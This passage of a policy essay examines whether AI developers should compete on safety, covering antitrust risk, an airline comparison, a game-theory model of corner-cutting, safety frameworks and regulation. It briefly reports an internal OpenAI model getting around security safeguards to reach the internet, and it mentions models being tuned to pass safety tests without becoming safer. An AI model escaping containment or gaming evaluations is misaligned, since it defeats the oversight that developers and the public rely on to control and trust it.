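Enforcing a slowdown creates a further legal problem. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would stop work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models. If each developer decided for itself whether to pause, the legal risk would be small, but developers would have little reason to trust that the others would pause too. They could reduce that doubt by signing separate contracts with a shared auditor that had the power to trigger pauses.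 This would carry more legal risk, and a direct agreement to pause would carry more still. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause reliable would also be good evidence of an illegal agreement.

An agreement to stay silent about safety would need much less monitoring, because anyone can see an advertisement that breaks it without inspecting a developer's computers. The agreement could therefore more easily be kept informal, but a court can still infer an informal agreement from messages, meetings and sudden changes in behaviour.

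Developers could avoid most of the antitrust risk of a slowdown if Congress required it, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The exemption that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed would also cover some agreed delays. The exemption would do little to protect an agreement to stop advertising safety, because such an agreement would be hard to describe as an action taken only to reduce a catastrophic risk.

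## Would the public be better off if AI developers stopped competing on safety?

Under the laws of late 2026, the public would probably not be better off if AI developers stopped competing on safety. Airlines can stay quiet about safety without much harm to passengers because regulators hold every airline to a high minimum standard. The minimum standard for AI developers is much lower, and competition gives them one of their few other reasons to be careful. But safety claims can also do harm, so the case for silence is worth considering.

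### The case for silence

Gioino argues that a company that keeps linking itself with safety reminds people that its product is dangerous. Airlines moved safety out of their advertising and into compulsory briefings, which they then turned into short films and songs. Anthropic, by contrast, ran a commercial in July 2026 about asking "hard questions" about AI. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, read it as a hint at human extinction.

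The investor Gavin Baker said the following month that Dario Amodei's warnings had contributed to an American backlash against AI, especially against data centres. According to Syzov (2026), in *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»*, he urged Amodei to be a more positive advocate for his industry. Amodei replied that he had written about as much on the benefits of AI as on its risks. He blamed a "crisis of trust", saying ordinary people suspect that companies and governments are always looking for new ways to cheat them.

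Even if Baker is right, the airline norm would only partly solve the problem, because a developer could obey it and still run frightening commercials. A wider silence might help the industry, but the public has different interests. Flying is much safer than driving, so an airline that frightens people into driving may cause deaths. But someone who avoids a chatbot out of fear doesn't usually do something deadlier instead. Voters also have to decide how strictly to regulate AI when nobody can yet measure the risk of a catastrophe, and they would decide worse if the people who know the technology best kept their worries to themselves.

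A better argument is that competition rewards developers for looking safe, which is easier than being safe. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, later said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. If Anthropic had admitted that a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds, it could have had to slow down while competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

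The pressure would be hard to detect from outside, because the tests are often inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer easily argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. Anthropic says it has added the stronger protections when in doubt, but a less careful company could use the same doubt as an excuse to leave them out.

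A developer that never advertised its safety would still face this temptation, because it too would want to avoid the downsides of a slowdown that Karnofsky described. Independent testers would help more than silence. Public claims also give critics something to hold a company to. *The MisAnthropic Statement* could accuse Anthropic of contradicting its own warnings because Anthropic had made them so publicly. An airline that has never claimed to be safer than its rivals is harder to embarrass in this way.

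Competition can also discourage developers from looking for their own failures. Suppose one developer has 20 serious incidents a year and detects half of them, while another has 40 and detects a tenth. If both report everything they find, the first reports ten and the second reports four. The first is twice as safe but looks two and a half times as dangerous, and the second's sales team could use the figures against it. This is a good reason to keep raw incident counts out of advertising, but a weaker reason to stop competing on safety altogether, because companies also hide failures from regulators and from people who might sue them.

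Finally, a developer that wins customers with its safety techniques has less reason to share them with rivals. This is a drawback of competing on safety, although carmakers and computer security firms share information about hazards while still competing on protection.

### Why developers might cut corners

Developers could safely stop competing on safety if they had enough other reasons to take care. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), an early study by three researchers then at OpenAI, argues that companies in most industries invest in safety because of customers, liability law and regulation, and that all three work less well in AI. Customers can't assess a complex model, and many of the people it could harm are not customers. A company can't pay for damage greater than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little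 to prevent the worst outcomes. Regulators may struggle to understand the technology, and developers can move to another country.

Competition makes this worse if being first is valuable, because time spent on safety delays a product. Askell and colleagues admit that being first is not always an advantage. When it is, they compare the developers' choice to a game in which each can be careful or cut corners. Being careful pays if

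*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *p* is the chance that the rival will be careful. The developer earns *a* if both are careful and *b* if it alone is careful. It earns *c* if it alone cuts corners and *d* if both do.

For example, let *a* be $10 billion, *b* $2 billion, *c* $12 billion and *d* $5 billion. If the rival is careful, a developer earns $12 billion by cutting corners and $10 billion by being careful. If the rival cuts corners, the developer earns $5 billion by doing the same and $2 billion by being careful. Both therefore cut corners and earn $5 billion each, although they would have earned $10 billion each if both had been careful. The public also bears extra risk.

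Suppose customers and recruits prefer the more careful developer, and their preference moves $2.5 billion from a careless developer to a careful one. Then *b* rises to $4.5 billion and *c* falls to $9.5 billion, so being careful pays whenever the rival is more likely than not to be careful too. If more than $3 billion moves, being careful pays whatever the rival does. An agreement not to compete on safety would remove this reward and bring back the original problem.

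A regulator could get the same result without help from customers. If it fined developers $4 billion for cutting corners, *c* would fall to $8 billion and *d* to $1 billion, and being careful would always be more profitable. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why silence matters less where regulation is strong.

### How the race to the top is meant to work

The race to the top depends on rewarding developers for being careful. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes several ways one developer can improve the others. It can publish safety techniques for them to adopt. It can attract talented staff with responsible practices, which competitors then copy to avoid losing recruits. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The developer can also publish detailed risk analyses that help the public and governments supervise the whole industry. Amodei compares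 the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because the pressure comes from many separate decisions.

Competition for recruits may push developers to prepare for the worst risks more than competition for customers does. An experienced researcher comparing two job offers knows far more than most customers about how well each developer is prepared for a catastrophe, and may care about it personally. But researchers also care about pay and interesting work. Amodei's evidence also comes from his own experience of hiring.

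Amodei acknowledges a problem with the theory. A developer has more influence over its rivals if it leads the industry, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole industry. If the race to the top depends on leading, each improvement in rivals' safety comes with faster progress towards more dangerous models. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but this is difficult to check because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

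### What rivals copied

The spread of written safety frameworks is the best test of the theory so far. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and hoped that other companies would introduce similar ones. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

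Before Anthropic weakened its policy in 2026, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies had "all followed suit" within a few months. He added that Anthropic sometimes followed them. The order of events fits his account, but Anthropic's example was not the only influence. METR had proposed policies of this kind, and OpenAI credits that proposal in its Frontier Governance Framework. Governments also pushed for such policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and Google DeepMind had released its own days earlier. Anthropic probably helped by showing that a company could adopt such a policy and still compete.

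A framework takes fairly little effort to write, so the spread of frameworks doesn't prove that companies became safer. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the company's April 2026 improvements but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability. But there is some evidence of practical change. Anthropic built filters, which it calls classifiers, to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and switched on the full set of stronger protections in May 2025. It says that some other companies have since introduced similar filters, and that its own protections were affordable.

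Voluntary frameworks also influenced the law. California, New York and the European Union now expect the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Legislators could copy a practice that several companies had already shown was workable, and require it of companies that would never have adopted it through competition alone.

### What happened when rivals did not follow

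Developers became more cautious about promises that could weaken their position in the market. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards "more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The conditions limit how far OpenAI could lower its standards, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

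Google DeepMind was also reluctant to act alone. Its researchers wrote that their security recommendations would work only if the whole industry adopted them, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

In February 2026, Anthropic made the largest retreat when it dropped its promise to hold back on its own. Semafor reported that an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word.

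Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a fuller defence, arguing that a developer that stopped alone would let the least careful companies set the pace and could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic also thought that some of its old requirements, such as protecting models from the most capable government hackers, might be impossible for one company to meet. But it acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stopped and careless ones carried on, had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise because it expected that situation, before competition had forced it to choose.

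The new promises depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic clearly has a lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as long as needed to contain catastrophic risk. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match or exceed them, delaying development if it has to. If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, Anthropic will make a serious effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay development.

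Those last two promises make the race to the top company policy, because they oblige Anthropic to respond when a rival improves. But Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay when it is in a close race with a careless competitor, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

Developers have still slowed down without a firm promise to do so. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet, and Anthropic announced its own delay in November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies acknowledged that delaying put them at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI was reacting to an incident, and both companies were under pressure from politicians and the public,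 so competition on safety may have had little to do with either decision.

The record suggests that competition can lead more companies to publish safety documents and adopt affordable safeguards, but it has not made them keep promises that could weaken their market position. An agreement to stop competing on safety would put those gains at risk without making companies any more likely to keep such promises.

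### Why airlines can afford to be quiet

Airlines don't have to rely on customers or recruits to reward caution. In OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Jack Clark point out that airlines benefit commercially from strict government oversight and detailed investigation of every incident. Passengers who know nothing about an airline's maintenance can still assume that it meets a high standard, and rivals can't undercut a careful airline by ignoring that standard.

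Askell and colleagues use the same idea to explain why drug companies don't compete by releasing unsafe medicines as quickly as possible. Regulation, liability and customers have raised the minimum level of safety a company can get away with. Competition can then push companies towards that minimum without making their products unacceptably dangerous.

Even so, Baladi argued in *Back to the future* (2015) that after a series of disasters in 2014, passengers would no longer take safety for granted, and established airlines could promote safety to stand out from budget ones. He cited a 2011 billboard in Australia that told passengers to expect a Qantas pilot on a Qantas flight, which implied that other pilots were worse. But if regulators already keep budget airlines safe, such a campaign mostly frightens people without helping them avoid much danger.

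### The floor for AI developers

AI developers in late 2026 have many duties to write and report, but few outsiders can stop them.

| | US airlines | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | Airlines, aircraft designs and pilots need government approval | Developers need no general licence to release a model |
| Inspection | Government inspectors check airlines and can demand changes | Outside checks are mostly voluntary, though Illinois will require audits from 2028 |
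| Power to intervene | The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airline | The United States has no comparable AI regulator, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| After an accident | An independent agency investigates and publishes its findings | Developers report serious incidents and usually investigate themselves |

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers only 72 hours to report. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in about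 eight minutes. Such a fine would not change the result of the game described earlier, although the bad publicity might.

Illinois has a similar law that starts at the same time. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could discover that a company was not following its own framework, but a company that faithfully followed a weak one might still pass. An airline, by contrast, can't choose to be inspected only against maintenance rules it wrote itself.

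The EU AI Act has more force. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework partly to explain how it meets these rules and California's.

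Companies that sign the European code of practice commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, according to METR (2025). If regulators judge this by what the best developers do, an improvement by one company can raise the legal standard for others. The standard would stay low if the industry stopped trying to do better. But the arrangement could also lead developers to agree privately not to introduce safeguards that would then become compulsory for all of them.

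Amodei's proposal for testing like the Federal Aviation Administration's would bring American minimum safety standards for AI much closer to those for airlines. He wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would leave states free in most areas to demand more. High minimum standards would weaken the case for competing on safety but not remove it, because regulators could still miss new dangers. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators may be too slow for a fast-moving technology. A developer that wants to be safer than the rules require may notice such dangers first.

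### Competing on results, sharing hazards

Developers could change how they compete on safety by advertising test results that outsiders can check, while sharing information about attacks, near misses and incidents. This is compatible with what Askell and colleagues mean by cooperation, which is taking enough care while continuing to compete.

Airlines share near misses confidentially, so that employees are less afraid to report them, but the public can read the findings after a crash. AI developers could likewise send each other prompt warnings about new ways of tricking models, while an independent body investigated serious incidents and published what went wrong. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to governments, other companies and civil society. These groups could then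 fix models, change rules or warn the people at risk.

If developers learned to pass safety tests without becoming safer, competition on test results would again reward the appearance of safety. Carmakers did something like this. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began testing crashes at the front corner on the driver's side. When it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had done well, only one did well again, so the Institute began testing both sides. AI testers could likewise change their attacks regularly and keep some of them secret.

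The public would lose little if developers stopped making claims that no test can confirm, such as calling their models the "best-aligned". It would lose more if they also stopped publishing the evidence behind such claims, because researchers, recruits and regulators can use that evidence even when customers can't.

Sharing could also strengthen competition on safety. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' protections only if it has strong evidence of what those protections are. In the game, a developer is more likely to be careful if it trusts its rival to be careful, and outside inspections or shared incident reports could give it a reason for that trust. A voluntary group can't provide such evidence about a company that refuses to join, and SpaceXAI is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum.
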